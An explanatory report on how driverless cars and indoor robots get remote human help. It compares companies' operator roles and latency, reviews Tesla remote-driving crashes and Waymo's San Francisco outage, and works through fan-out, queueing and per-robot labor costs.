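Evidence is scarcest for cleaning and delivery robots in schools. Manufacturers sell self-driving floor scrubbers to schools, but public figures on how often caretakers have to rescue them are hard to find. Delivery robots are more common on university campuses, where the people around them are adults, so their record there is a poor guide to how they would perform in a primary school.

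A school can avoid most of the danger to pupils by running a floor scrubber in the evening. Few people are in the building then, so a robot that jams under a table at eight o'clock may stay there until morning. Remote staff could tell the caretaker where it is, or drive it free if the product allows that. During the day plenty of adults are nearby, but a teacher can't leave a class of young children alone to deal with a robot in the corridor. The school office or a caretaker therefore has to be the first contact for problems with the robot, and the teacher only needs to know how to stop it.

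## How driverless cars get remote help

Driverless vehicle companies have published more about remote help than the makers of hospital, school or household robots have. In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey sent 14 questions about remote help to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven replied, and his office compared their answers. The companies explained how a vehicle gets help and what an operator may do, but not how often their vehicles need help.

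### One request, step by step

Suppose a Waymo car reaches roadworks where the cones stand so unevenly that they could be closing either of two lanes. Waymo's letter to Markey and Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describe what would happen next:

1. The car sends a question, such as which lane the cones close. It stays in control and keeps trying to work out the answer itself.
2. Waymo's system assigns the question to a free agent who is certified for that type of request. The simplest requests are checks on whether the cabin is empty or clean, and the hardest ask for a path around an obstacle.
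3. The agent sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected. The agent can also rewind the video.
4. The agent answers the question, tells the car to use a particular lane or proposes a path.
5. The car compares the answer with its latest sensor data and then uses, delays or rejects it.
6. The agent returns to a pool and takes the next request, usually from a different car.

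On average, the car has its answer within seconds. In most cases, it has already settled the question and no longer needs one.

Waymo has published two examples that show what the car can check for itself. In one, an agent suggested a path, but the car waited because it had detected a cyclist about to cross that path. In the other, an agent guided a car into a private driveway, which Waymo's cars normally avoid, so that a truck could pass on a narrow, blocked street. The car's sensors can confirm that a driveway is empty, but the car depends on the agent to judge whether using it is reasonable. Koopman's warning about wrong answers applies to such judgments.

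### What operators may do at each company

Six of the seven companies say their operators only advise. The table combines the companies' letters with figures that Markey's staff obtained later.

| Company | What the operator may do | One-way latency | What the vehicle does without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Give information or advice | Not disclosed | Makes a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway |
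| May Mobility | Approve or suggest choices outside the car's pre-approved behavior | Usually 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms | Not stated |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another path | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back | Moves to a safe position or stays in one, and stops |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms | Comes to a safe state |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path, nudge the car forward or back, and drive it at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed | Not stated |
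| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest lanes or paths | Median 150 ms from US centers, 250 ms from abroad | Drives on until it finds a place to pull over |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | At worst 333 ms (direction not stated) | Pulls over |

Only Tesla reports direct remote driving, which its letter describes as a last resort. An operator can take over only at 2 mph or less, and the car's software then limits the speed to 10 mph. Tesla argues that remote driving lets it move a badly placed car out of the way without waiting for field staff or emergency services.

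Waymo has a much more limited tool for a car that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent in the United States can prompt the car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used the tool outside training.

*Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows* (Lambert, 2026) says that by October 2026, Tesla had reported five crashes in which a remote operator was driving. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes the first three. In Austin, one operator drove up a curb into a metal fence at 8 mph, and another hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. In Houston, an operator trying to free a car from a dead-end street drove it down a grassy slope onto a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. In the last two crashes, both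 in August, remotely driven cars touched a parked SUV in Dallas and a dumpster in Austin at about 1 mph or less. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* adds that the cars in the first two crashes each carried a safety monitor but no passengers.

The federal data consist of crash reports, so they leave out remote takeovers that went well. That is why every takeover in them ended in a collision, a point Lambert stresses. Tesla has not published its total number of takeovers, and five crashes would be a terrible record for 100 takeovers but might be a good one for 10,000. The reports do show that a low speed limit does not prevent collisions. All five crashes happened below Tesla's limit of 10 mph, and three happened at or below 2 mph, the limit for Waymo's tool. A lower limit mainly reduces the damage, since a car at 9 mph has about 20 times as much energy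 as the same car at 2 mph.

### How much the delay matters

The latency figures are hard to compare because some are medians, some are typical ranges and some are worst cases. They also exclude the time an operator needs to look at the scene and answer. If a Waymo agent takes five seconds to reply, basing that agent in the Philippines instead of the United States adds about 0.2 seconds of round-trip delay, or 4 percent. A car traveling at 30 mph covers 67 meters in those five seconds, so its software has to avoid collisions by itself wherever the agent is.

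Markey's office and Waymo also disagree about whether distance causes the delay. Waymo says distance matters much less than the route through the network, and that its US centers have the same latency although they are more than 1,000 miles apart. Markey's office replies that the overseas figure is two-thirds higher. Physics partly supports both arguments. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200,000 km per second, so 1,000 miles adds about 8 ms. The 11,000 km between the Philippines and California adds at least 55 ms, about half of the difference Waymo reports.

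Delay is a more serious problem for Tesla's remote driving. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous, but it found no study or federal standard that sets a limit for remote assistance. Tesla has not disclosed its latency, although its software checks connection quality before accepting an operator's commands.

### When nobody can help

Markey's office argues that if a car pulls over when it loses its connection, it must depend on its remote operators. It does depend on them to finish the trip, but that doesn't show that it needs them to avoid a crash. The office's stronger objection is that pulling over requires the car to find a safe place to stop without advice. A car that needed help identifying the open lane may also be unable to identify which side of the road is safe to stop on.

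Even a car that has stopped safely can endanger other people. During a mass shooting in Austin in 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance, according to Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026). Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that a police officer needed about 30 seconds to get into the car and nearly a minute more to switch off the automated system and drive it to a parking garage. Waymo says the whole episode took less than three minutes.

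Remote driving of the kind Tesla uses might have cleared the street sooner, or the operator might have hit something in the confusion. Waymo's remote staff advise the car instead of driving it. This avoids crashes caused by remote drivers, but if advice doesn't get the car moving, someone on the spot has to move it. Waymo ordinarily sends roadside staff to do this, but an ambulance blocked by the car can't wait for them.

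### The dispute over how often people help

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles get help. His office argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy, and that the public needs the figure to judge the risk. Waymo, May Mobility and Tesla consider such information confidential, and Waymo says competitors could use it to track its engineering progress. Nuro says that disclosing details of its operations could expose security weaknesses.

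Waymo and May Mobility also argue that the raw number of requests for help would mislead people. Waymo considers the number irrelevant to how well its cars drive, because they resolve most requests themselves. May Mobility points out that companies have no standard way of counting requests.

The best historical evidence comes from Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, which disclosed its figures in November 2023. Gizmodo reports that chief executive Kyle Vogt posted some of them in the comments on the website Hacker News, after The New York Times had written about how often Cruise's staff intervened. Cruise gave further details to CNBC, whose report appears in Newsio's *Cruise confirms robotaxis rely on human assistance every four to five miles* (2023):

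- Cars received remote assistance 2 to 4 percent of the time they drove without anyone aboard to take over.
- A car started a session every four to five miles.
- Staff answered more than 98 percent of sessions within three seconds.
- One assistant covered roughly 15 to 20 cars.

If the cars averaged 10 mph in city traffic, the first two figures imply that they started a session every 24 to 30 minutes and that each session lasted roughly 30 to 70 seconds. Vogt said that many sessions were confirmations that took only seconds, so some of the others must have lasted several minutes. He also said that the cars often requested help before they had determined that they needed it, and that many resolved the problem before a person looked at it.

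Cruise's figures support the argument against using raw counts of requests. Suppose one fleet sends 2,000 requests in 10,000 miles and resolves 1,900 of them without human help, leaving 100 for people to answer. A second fleet sends 500 requests over the same distance but resolves just 100, leaving 400. The second fleet needs four times as much human help even though it sends a quarter as many requests.

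However, Markey also asked what share of sessions led to human input that changed the car's driving plan. That figure would correct much of the distortion in the raw count, but the companies withheld it too. Their objection to the raw count is a reason to publish more detail. Competitors could plausibly learn something from monthly figures for each city, but a single annual average would reveal much less. Until Waymo publishes such a figure, nobody outside the company can check its statement that requests per mile have fallen materially.

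Markey's argument also has a weakness, because frequent requests for help don't show that a car is unsafe. Miller (2026), in *Waymo’s Remote Assistance Isn’t Scandalous*, compares remote assistance to a taxi driver calling a dispatcher. Miller argues that a car that asks when it is unsure is better than one that guesses or freezes, and that the industry's mistake is its reluctance to discuss the practice. *Cruise Reports Lots Of Human Oversight Of Robotaxis, Is That Bad?* likewise argues that asking for help a few times an hour was not a safety problem and did not make Cruise's service unprofitable.

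A low request rate can be a bad sign, because a car that misreads a scene with high confidence doesn't request help. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California, on November 5, 2026. Six days later, after another incident in which a car tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles, the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. If the cars near Burlingame misread the closed road as open, they would not have requested help, and the error would not have raised Waymo's request rate.

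Crash rates are a more direct measure of safety. Waymo reports that over more than 270 million miles, its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers. That figure covers the cars and their remote agents, so it doesn't measure how safe the cars would be alone. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the software also changes too often to draw firm conclusions from past driving. Reimer calls the cars "highly automated" rather than autonomous, and thinks companies would earn more trust by being open about the people who help the cars remotely.

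Crash rates and request rates don't measure how often operators give wrong answers. Cruise's disclosure left this out too. A month before the disclosure, one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another driver's car threw her into its path. Cruise declined to say whether the car had called a remote assistant or whether a person had authorized it to move. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, told CNBC that she wanted to know this.

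### Cars compared with indoor robots

Driverless cars differ from indoor robots in ways that affect what an operator can safely do.

| | Driverless car | Indoor robot |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Often 30 mph or more | Walking pace or slower |
| Contact | Should touch nothing | Has to touch objects and sometimes people |
| Tasks | Driving | Deliveries for some robots, many kinds of chores for others |
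| Rules | Traffic law, which all drivers share | Different in every home, ward and classroom |
| Stopping | Usually safe at the roadside | Safe for some tasks and dangerous in others |
| Network | Cellular, along changing routes | Mostly Wi-Fi, in the same building every day |
| Privacy | Cameras mostly film public streets | Cameras film homes, patients and children |
| Public reporting | US companies must report crashes | No comparable public database |

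Low speed makes direct teleoperation more practical indoors. During a 250 ms delay, a car at 30 mph travels 3.4 meters, while a delivery robot at one meter per second travels 25 cm. A two-tonne car at 30 mph has about 180,000 joules of kinetic energy, compared with about 70 for a robot as heavy as Moxi at walking pace. Tesla's crashes are still a warning for hospitals because they happened at low speed in places that resemble a crowded corridor, such as an alley and a gap between parked vehicles.

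Physical contact is the most important difference between cars and robots with arms, because it weakens the software's ability to reject bad advice. A car can refuse any path that leads into an obstacle, but a table-clearing robot has to touch a cup to pick it up. Robot software has to distinguish a firm grip from a crushing one, and a hand that steadies a patient from one that pushes. The car companies' assurance that software will catch an operator's dangerous mistake is therefore less convincing for a robot with arms.

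The variety of tasks and rules makes it harder to train operators of indoor robots. Remote agents for driverless cars face a limited set of recurring questions, and a driver's license at least shows that they have learned traffic rules. Markey's office objects that Waymo's agents in the Philippines, about half of the total, hold local licenses instead of US ones. Waymo replies that it trains them in US road rules. Operators of household robots have no shared set of rules to learn, because families may differ on things like whether the robot can throw away an open letter. Operators need the household's instructions on the screen, and the robot must be able to send questions to the owner.

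A driverless car can usually wait for help at the side of the road, but a robot in a hospital corridor has nowhere to pull over, and a robot arm may be holding something hot. Indoor robots' connections are easier to improve because the robots use the same rooms every day. A hospital can map where its Wi-Fi fails and add equipment there, but a robotaxi company can't rebuild the cellular network along every street.

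Car companies can also protect passengers' privacy by limiting remote staff to views outside the car. Motional's agents see through the exterior cameras and have no access to the cameras or microphones in the cabin. Household robots can't offer the same protection because their operators need to see inside the home. On storage, May Mobility says it doesn't keep the raw data streamed to an operator after the session ends, but it records operators' screens throughout their shifts for training and other internal purposes. A similar policy in a hospital would leave the company with video of patients.

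Public reporting has revealed mistakes that would probably have stayed hidden if they had happened indoors. Tesla used to ask NHTSA to redact the descriptions in its crash reports. When it stopped in May 2026, the public learned that remote operators had been driving in two of the crashes. Tesla's report on the Houston crash was its first to list a remote operator in the field that records who was driving. Incident reports on indoor robots would need a similar field for who was controlling the robot.

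### Practices that robot companies could adopt

Robot companies could copy the limits Tesla places on direct control. The car must be stationary before an operator starts to drive. The software checks the connection and the car's condition, then limits speed and acceleration. A robot with arms would also need limits on force and on how close it may come to a person's face. May Mobility's system blocks expired commands, and an indoor robot's software should do the same.

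Certifying agents by type of request would also work for indoor robots. Waymo's software opens a tool only to agents who have passed the test for it, so an agent can't attempt a harder request to save time. A hospital robot company could certify one group to guide an empty cart past a bed and a smaller group to move an arm near a patient. Household chores are too varied for a separate test on each, but a company could sort requests by what might go wrong. Looking through the camera would need the lowest qualification, followed by moving the base, handling objects and touching a person.

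Robot companies could log remote sessions in much the same way as driverless car companies do. May Mobility records every operator's proposal in the vehicle's log and opens a ticket for later review. Tesla audits a selection of sessions every week, which can catch poor answers that happened to cause no harm. Companies whose robots work indoors would also have to limit who can watch the recordings.

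An outside audit is useful if the auditor has a suitable standard. To audit Waymo's program, TÜV SÜD staff spent several days at one of the centers and checked whether the agents' work counted as assistance or remote driving. They used guidelines from an industry group, and Interiano says Aurora led the effort to define the terms. Passing the audit is less impressive because the industry wrote the standard. Robot companies would need guidelines that also cover contact and privacy, preferably written with hospitals, patients and households.

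Interventions per mile is a poor measure for most indoor robots. A laundry-folding robot may work all day without going anywhere, and a delivery robot may need help more often in one elevator than in a mile of corridor. Robot companies should instead report interventions per task, along with the minutes of human control and the number of tasks the robot failed to finish.

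## How many robots one person can supervise

The number of robots one person can supervise, which researchers call fan-out, depends largely on how often the robots need help and how long each intervention takes. The usual formula gives an upper limit that operators rarely reach, because robots often need help at the same time.

### Fan-out

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich calculate fan-out from two times. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after a person stops attending to it. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to get it working again.

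fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a hospital delivery robot runs for 30 minutes between problems and an operator needs 1 minute to solve each one, fan-out is 30/1 + 1 = 31. While the first robot works for 30 minutes, the operator can spend a minute on each of 30 others before returning to it.

This works only if each robot gets stuck just as the operator finishes with the one before. If problems arise at random, robots have to wait. For one operator and 31 such robots, a standard queueing calculation gives an average wait of about four minutes for a one-minute fix, with about 27 robots working at any moment. With 20 robots, the average wait falls to about 75 seconds.

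The formula also leaves out the time spent switching between robots, unless interaction time includes it. If the operator needs an extra minute to find the robot on the screen and understand its surroundings, each problem takes two minutes and fan-out drops from 31 to 16. Olsen and Goodrich divide an interaction into choosing a robot, understanding its situation, deciding what it should do and giving the command. They think understanding each new situation probably limits fan-out more than anything else, however capable the robots are. Understanding the situation also gets harder as the fleet grows, because the operator has more robots to remember.

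A high fan-out can be misleading. If the delivery robots drive at half speed, they may take 60 minutes instead of 30 to reach the next obstacle, which raises fan-out from 31 to 61 without any extra deliveries. Fan-out also depends on the operator's trust in the robot. Olsen and Goodrich found that people step in sooner when they doubt a robot's abilities, so the same robot can have a shorter neglect time with a nervous operator.

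Interaction time is hard to measure with a stopwatch because much of it is thinking. Olsen and Goodrich suggest giving a person more robots than they can handle, counting how many are working on average, and solving the formula for interaction time. If someone keeps six robots working and each can run alone for ten minutes, the interaction time is 10/(6 − 1) = 2 minutes, even if the person touches the controls for only 30 seconds. *Fan-out*, by Olsen and Wood, likewise calculates the effort from measurements of fan-out and of how long robots stay active.

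### How long requests wait

Companies usually have several operators share a fleet. Suppose 100 robots each request help once an hour, and each request takes two minutes. That makes 200 minutes of work per hour, enough to occupy 3.33 operators full time. Three operators could not keep up. Four could, but they would be busy 83 percent of the time, and all four would often be occupied when a new request arrived.

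The Erlang C formula, named after a Danish telephone engineer, gives the probability that a request has to wait. With a load of *a* = 3.33 and four operators, the calculation is:

*X* = (*a*⁴/24) × 4/(4 − *a*) = 30.9

probability of waiting = *X* / (1 + *a* + *a*²/2 + *a*³/6 + *X*) = 30.9/46.9 = 66 percent

The average wait is the probability that a request has to wait, times the length of a request, divided by the number of spare operators. Here that is 0.66 × 2/(4 − 3.33), or about two minutes. Adding one or two operators shortens the wait considerably.

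| Operators | Share of time busy | Requests that wait | Average wait, all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 83% | 66% | 2 minutes |
| 5 | 67% | 33% | 24 seconds |
| 6 | 56% | 15% | 7 seconds |
| 7 | 48% | 6% | 2 seconds |

The averages include requests that an operator answers at once. With six operators, 15 percent of requests have to wait, and those wait an average of 45 seconds. A wait that long is acceptable for a cart beside a wall but not for a robot holding a hot cup over a patient.

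Sharing operators across sites saves a lot of labor. If ten hospitals each had ten of these robots and one operator, a third of requests would wait, and the average wait would be a minute. Five operators shared by all ten hospitals would answer faster than the ten separate ones, because any idle operator could help a robot at any hospital. But the shared operators would have to know every building. One who had to look up where the fire doors are would need more than two minutes.

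Erlang C assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that their lengths follow a particular distribution (many short, a few very long), that any operator can take any request, and that operators answer in order of arrival. It also assumes that robots waiting for help don't reduce the number of new requests, so it slightly overestimates waits for a fleet of 100. The most dangerous assumption is independence, because a single event can stop many robots at once. False alerts also add to the load, since an operator must check each one before dismissing it.

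### When many robots need help at once

Suppose a power failure switches off the elevators and automatic doors, and requests from the 100 robots triple to 300 an hour. Six operators working at their usual speed can clear only 180 an hour, so the backlog initially grows by 120 an hour. The growth slows as more robots get stuck, because a stuck robot doesn't run into new problems. If each working robot needs help three times an hour, the backlog levels off when 60 robots are working and 40 are stuck. Each request then waits about 11 minutes, compared with 7 seconds on a normal day.

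Requests can also arrive in a batch. If 12 robots stop together outside a broken elevator and all six operators are free, six robots get help immediately and the other six wait two minutes. The average wait is one minute, even if the day's total number of requests is ordinary. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) presents a method for calculating how many staff a support center for driverless vehicles needs when requests arrive in batches.

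*Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) describes an extreme case in which a lockdown leaves many automated vehicles needing remote drivers at once. An earlier estimate, based on queueing theory, was that 19,072 remote operators could support all driving in the United States if every vehicle were automated. In the lockdown, those operators would face 147,000 simultaneous requests, or nearly eight each.

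Stuck robots can also block other robots. In San Francisco in December 2025, some robotaxis blocked others, and Stanford CIS, a center for internet law, notes that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first. This is difficult for a remote assistance system that handles each car separately. Similarly, if nine robots in a hospital corridor were waiting behind a tenth, the operator would need to see that the tenth was blocking the rest.

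### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But sometimes a car asks a remote agent to confirm that it should proceed, and it waits at the intersection for the answer. In a January filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) described how the day went:

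1. From about noon, cars met dark traffic lights and crossed them without notable trouble.
2. At about 3 p.m., Waymo began calling cars back because its own facilities had lost power.
3. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose far above their usual level. Agents took longer to answer, and some cars stood still at dark intersections.
4. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended rides and hurried to park its cars or return them to depots.
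5. The next day, it resumed service except where the power was still out.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the regulator's definition, a car could not continue without outside help. In more than 96 percent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, staff or emergency workers had to retrieve it. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, counts at least 63 retrievals, which fits Waymo's percentage. SFCTA also describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure is the number of stops, which averaged almost two per car. Waymo says some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

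Most dark intersections caused no problem. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day and attributes the delays to "a concentrated spike" in requests. A rough calculation supports this explanation. If all 7,000 crossings had needed a 30-second confirmation and were spread evenly over 11 hours, about five agents could have handled the work. If half of them had come within a single hour, Waymo would have needed at least 29 agents for that hour, plus some spare capacity. Waymo has not published the number of requests or how many agents were on duty that evening, so outsiders can't calculate how understaffed it was.

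Lost connections may have contributed as well. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks. A car that can't reach an agent looks the same from the street as a car waiting for a free agent, but hiring more agents would help only the waiting car.

SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The mayor eventually reached Waymo's executives directly. If a company staffs its hotline only for ordinary days, the hotline will be overloaded at the same time as remote assistance, because the same stuck cars generate calls to both.

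Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. The timeline partly supports this, since Waymo took nearly an hour after the surge in requests to decide to suspend rides. Waymo told city supervisors in March that it had wanted passengers to finish their trips and that the power company's estimates of when the lights would return had been too optimistic. But the software also contributed. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and had not adjusted them for a fleet large enough to send hundreds at once.

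Waymo has since added an alert that warns staff when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase. Staff can also mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives every car there the context to send fewer requests. When all the cars share a problem, this works better than adding agents because one human decision replaces hundreds. A hospital could similarly let an operator mark a broken elevator once for all its robots.

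Waymo also told the supervisors that it had introduced a form of triage for urgent problems and given its hotline staff more training. It now keeps a line of communication open during large events, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. But the company declined to say when it would have more capacity to respond. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood argued that it needs a much larger workforce for emergencies. Missy Cummings argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage showed a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance.

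Other kinds of emergencies have since disrupted Waymo's service. On July 4, 2026, Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). Remote agents can't recharge a car, so problems like this need staff on the street. Before a storm on November 18, Waymo reduced its fleet, then paused service at about 11 a.m. when streets flooded (The Machine Record, 2026, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). Several cars still caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Taking cars off the road early means fewer can get stuck, but it works only for emergencies that someone can forecast.

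### Choosing which robot to help first

When robots outnumber free operators, a person or software has to choose which robot gets help. Olsen and Goodrich compare three methods. Software can show the operator each robot in turn, which takes the operator no effort but may leave the most urgent robot until last. The operator can choose from an overview, which takes longer as the fleet grows. Software can also rank the robots by need, which is fast but depends on how need is measured. If it ranks them by lack of progress, a robot with a broken wheel may stay at the top of the list even though the operator can't help it.

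Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, studied ranking in a fleet whose robots share one policy and learn from the help they receive. They judge a method by its return on human effort:

return on human effort = (people / robots) × total reward / (1 + total time spent helping)

In the experiments, each completed task earns a reward of 1, and one unit of human time is 100 simulation steps. If 10 people supervise 100 robots that complete 1,000 tasks with 20,000 steps of help, the return is 0.1 × 1,000/201, or about 0.5. The return roughly doubles if the robots complete as many tasks with half the help.

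The measure is suited to comparing methods with the same staff, but not to choosing how many staff to employ, because it counts the time people spend helping but not the time they spend waiting for requests. In this example, adding ten people who never do anything would raise the first factor from 0.1 to 0.2 and so double the return, but it would also double the employer's wage bill. The measure also gives a dropped cup and an injured patient the same weight unless the reward accounts for the difference.

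At every step, the software assigns people as follows:

1. It gives each robot a priority score, with zero for a robot that should not get help.
2. A person who is already helping a robot stays for a minimum time, and stays longer if the robot still has high priority.
3. Each free person goes to the highest-scoring robot that nobody is helping.
4. If every remaining robot has a score of zero, free people stay free.

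The researchers' preferred ranking puts robots that are already stuck first, then robots whose policy is uncertain, then robots that are likely to get stuck soon. Early in training, it reverses part of this order and leaves stuck robots idle, because a robot with a weak policy would soon get stuck again. People's time is better spent steering other robots, which gives the policy examples to learn from.

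Hoque and colleagues tested the ranking on 100 simulated robots with 10 supervisors. The robots were two-legged walkers, four-legged walkers or hands turning a cube. With all three kinds, the ranking led to more completed tasks and a higher return on human effort (up to 8.8 times higher) than the alternatives did. When they ran the trained policies again with nobody steering, the preferred ranking had not always produced a better policy. Its policy completed more tasks than the one from randomly assigned help with the four-legged walkers (257 against 207) and slightly more with the two-legged ones (771 against 746), but fewer with the cube (about 6,030 against 7,360).

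A single supervisor of 100 walking robots spent all their time resetting fallen ones, because the robots fell faster than one supervisor could reset them. Adding supervisors increased the number of completed tasks, but 50 supervisors achieved little more than 25, and the return on human effort was highest with 10. The return was also better when supervisors had to stay with a robot for at least five steps before switching to another than when the minimum was one step or 20.

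These supervisors were computer programs that already knew how to do the task. They never got tired, understood every situation immediately, and moved between robots without delay. The simulations therefore left out the time a person needs to switch between robots, which Olsen and Goodrich consider very important. A ratio of ten robots per supervisor works under those conditions but is too optimistic for people.

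The physical test did use human supervisors. Two of the researchers oversaw four robot arms, which had to push a small cube to a target. A supervisor could steer an arm over the internet by choosing one of four pushes, or put the cube back by hand when it had slid out of reach. Over three trials of 250 steps per arm, the preferred ranking again did best, but only by a small margin. This may be partly because people choose arbitrarily between two equally good pushes, which makes the policy seem uncertain when it doesn't need help. With two arms per person, the test is also weak evidence about supervising large fleets.

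*IIFL* (Datta, Hoque and colleagues, 2023) addressed this false uncertainty by comparing the full range of actions that two policies rate as good, so two valid routes around an obstacle aren't counted as uncertainty. In another test, with four robot arms and two people, its return on human effort was 4.5 times as high as that of the alternatives.

Zhai and colleagues' twelve-robot setup reduces switching in a different way: the person on the floor decides which robot needs help, so the person in the headset doesn't have to. After several rounds of training, the robots succeeded in 80 to 95 percent of attempts at four tasks and completed tasks 1.7 to 4.2 times as fast as they had at the start. Those gains come from the training as well as the staffing, so they don't show that six robots per person is the best ratio. Because only one person wears a headset, a second robot that needs remote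 control at the same time has to wait.

Other researchers are adding the human limits that Fleet-DAgger left out. *Communication-Aware Heterogeneous Graph Learning for Decentralized Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) presents a simulated test in which supervisors differ in skill and get tired, and messages between people and robots are limited. These message limits can delay the information that software needs to reassign a supervisor in time.

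### Ratios in practice

Companies and researchers report very different ratios, partly because they count different things.

| Service or study | Robots per person on duty | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Tau's cleaning robots | 1 | Controls or watches one robot for the whole visit |
| Remotely driven trucks (simulation) | About 1.7 before losses rise steeply | Drives |
| Zhai and colleagues' robot arms | 6 | One person watches and resets, the other takes control |
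| Cruise's robotaxis, 2023 | 15 to 20 | Answers requests |
| Shelf-stocking robots in Japan | Perhaps 20 | Monitors, and sometimes takes control |
| Waymo's robotaxis, February 2026 | 43 | Answers requests |

The truck figure comes from *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023), which found that losses grew exponentially when there were fewer than 0.6 operators per vehicle. A remote driver can't look after two moving trucks at once, so one operator can cover more than one truck only because trucks spend some of their time parked. Tau's operators can't control two robots at once either, and its robots work for the whole visit. The Gadgeteer suggests watching whether Tau's operators start to supervise more visits than they drive, which would be the first sign that the service needs less labor per robot.

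Cruise is a rare case where the fan-out formula can be compared with actual staffing. Its cars received help 2 to 4 percent of the time, so the formula gives a fan-out of 25 to 50 cars per assistant. The company assigned only 15 to 20 cars to each assistant, which kept assistants busy 30 to 80 percent of the time. Their spare time helps explain how they answered more than 98 percent of sessions within three seconds.

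The figure for Japan is an estimate based on a Rest of World report of about 60 workers in Manila and robots in more than 300 shops. Staffing one position around the clock takes about 4.2 people working 40 hours a week, so about 14 of the 60 would be on duty at a time. If each shop has one robot, each worker on duty would supervise about 21. If most of the 60 work the same shift, each would supervise closer to 5 during that shift.

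In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles. This ratio doesn't measure the agents' workload, because some of the vehicles were parked and agents don't watch the rest. The statement that gives these figures also reports more than 400,000 rides a week. With 70 agents always on duty, their shifts total 11,760 hours a week, or at most 1.8 minutes per ride. That includes time spent waiting for requests, so the average help per ride must be shorter. It excludes the time of roadside crews and of staff who talk to passengers.

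The figure of 70 is easy to misread. The Voice of San Francisco describes it as Waymo's entire group of remote assistants, but keeping 70 people on duty around the clock would take a staff of nearly 300. The ratio is also out of date, since *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) puts the fleet at 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles by October. Without a count of assistants from the same time, it is unclear whether each one now covers more cars.

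### What an operator costs per robot-hour

The labor cost of supervising a robot for an hour is the operator's hourly cost divided by the number of robots per operator on duty. The table compares an operator who costs $20 an hour with one who costs $2. The lower figure is close to the pay of the workers in Manila, who earn $250 to $315 a month, or $1.40 to $1.90 an hour if they work full time. Employers also pay for managers, equipment and training, so their costs are higher.

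| Robots per operator | At $20 an hour | At $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20.00 | $2.00 |
| 6 | $3.33 | $0.33 |
| 17 (100 robots, 6 operators) | $1.20 | $0.12 |
| 43 | $0.47 | $0.05 |

Paying one operator $20 an hour to supervise each robot would use up two-thirds of the $30 that Tau charged at launch, before the cost of the robot. Going from one robot per operator to six saves $16.67 per robot-hour, while going from 17 to 43 saves only 73 cents. A company that already has a high ratio gains little by raising it further, and could easily lose more money from the longer waits than it saves on operators.

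Low wages weaken the incentive to make robots more independent. Labor costs $2 per robot-hour whether a $2-an-hour operator controls one robot or a $20-an-hour operator supervises ten. A company can therefore save as much by moving the work abroad as by improving its software until each operator can supervise ten times as many robots, and moving the work is probably quicker.

Idle time is a large part of the cost. In the fleet of 100 robots with six operators, each two-minute request takes 67 cents of labor at $20 an hour, but the company pays $1.20 per request because the operators are busy only 56 percent of the time. Cutting the staff to four would lower this to 80 cents, but it would raise the average wait from 7 seconds to two minutes and leave operators little time to rest between requests.

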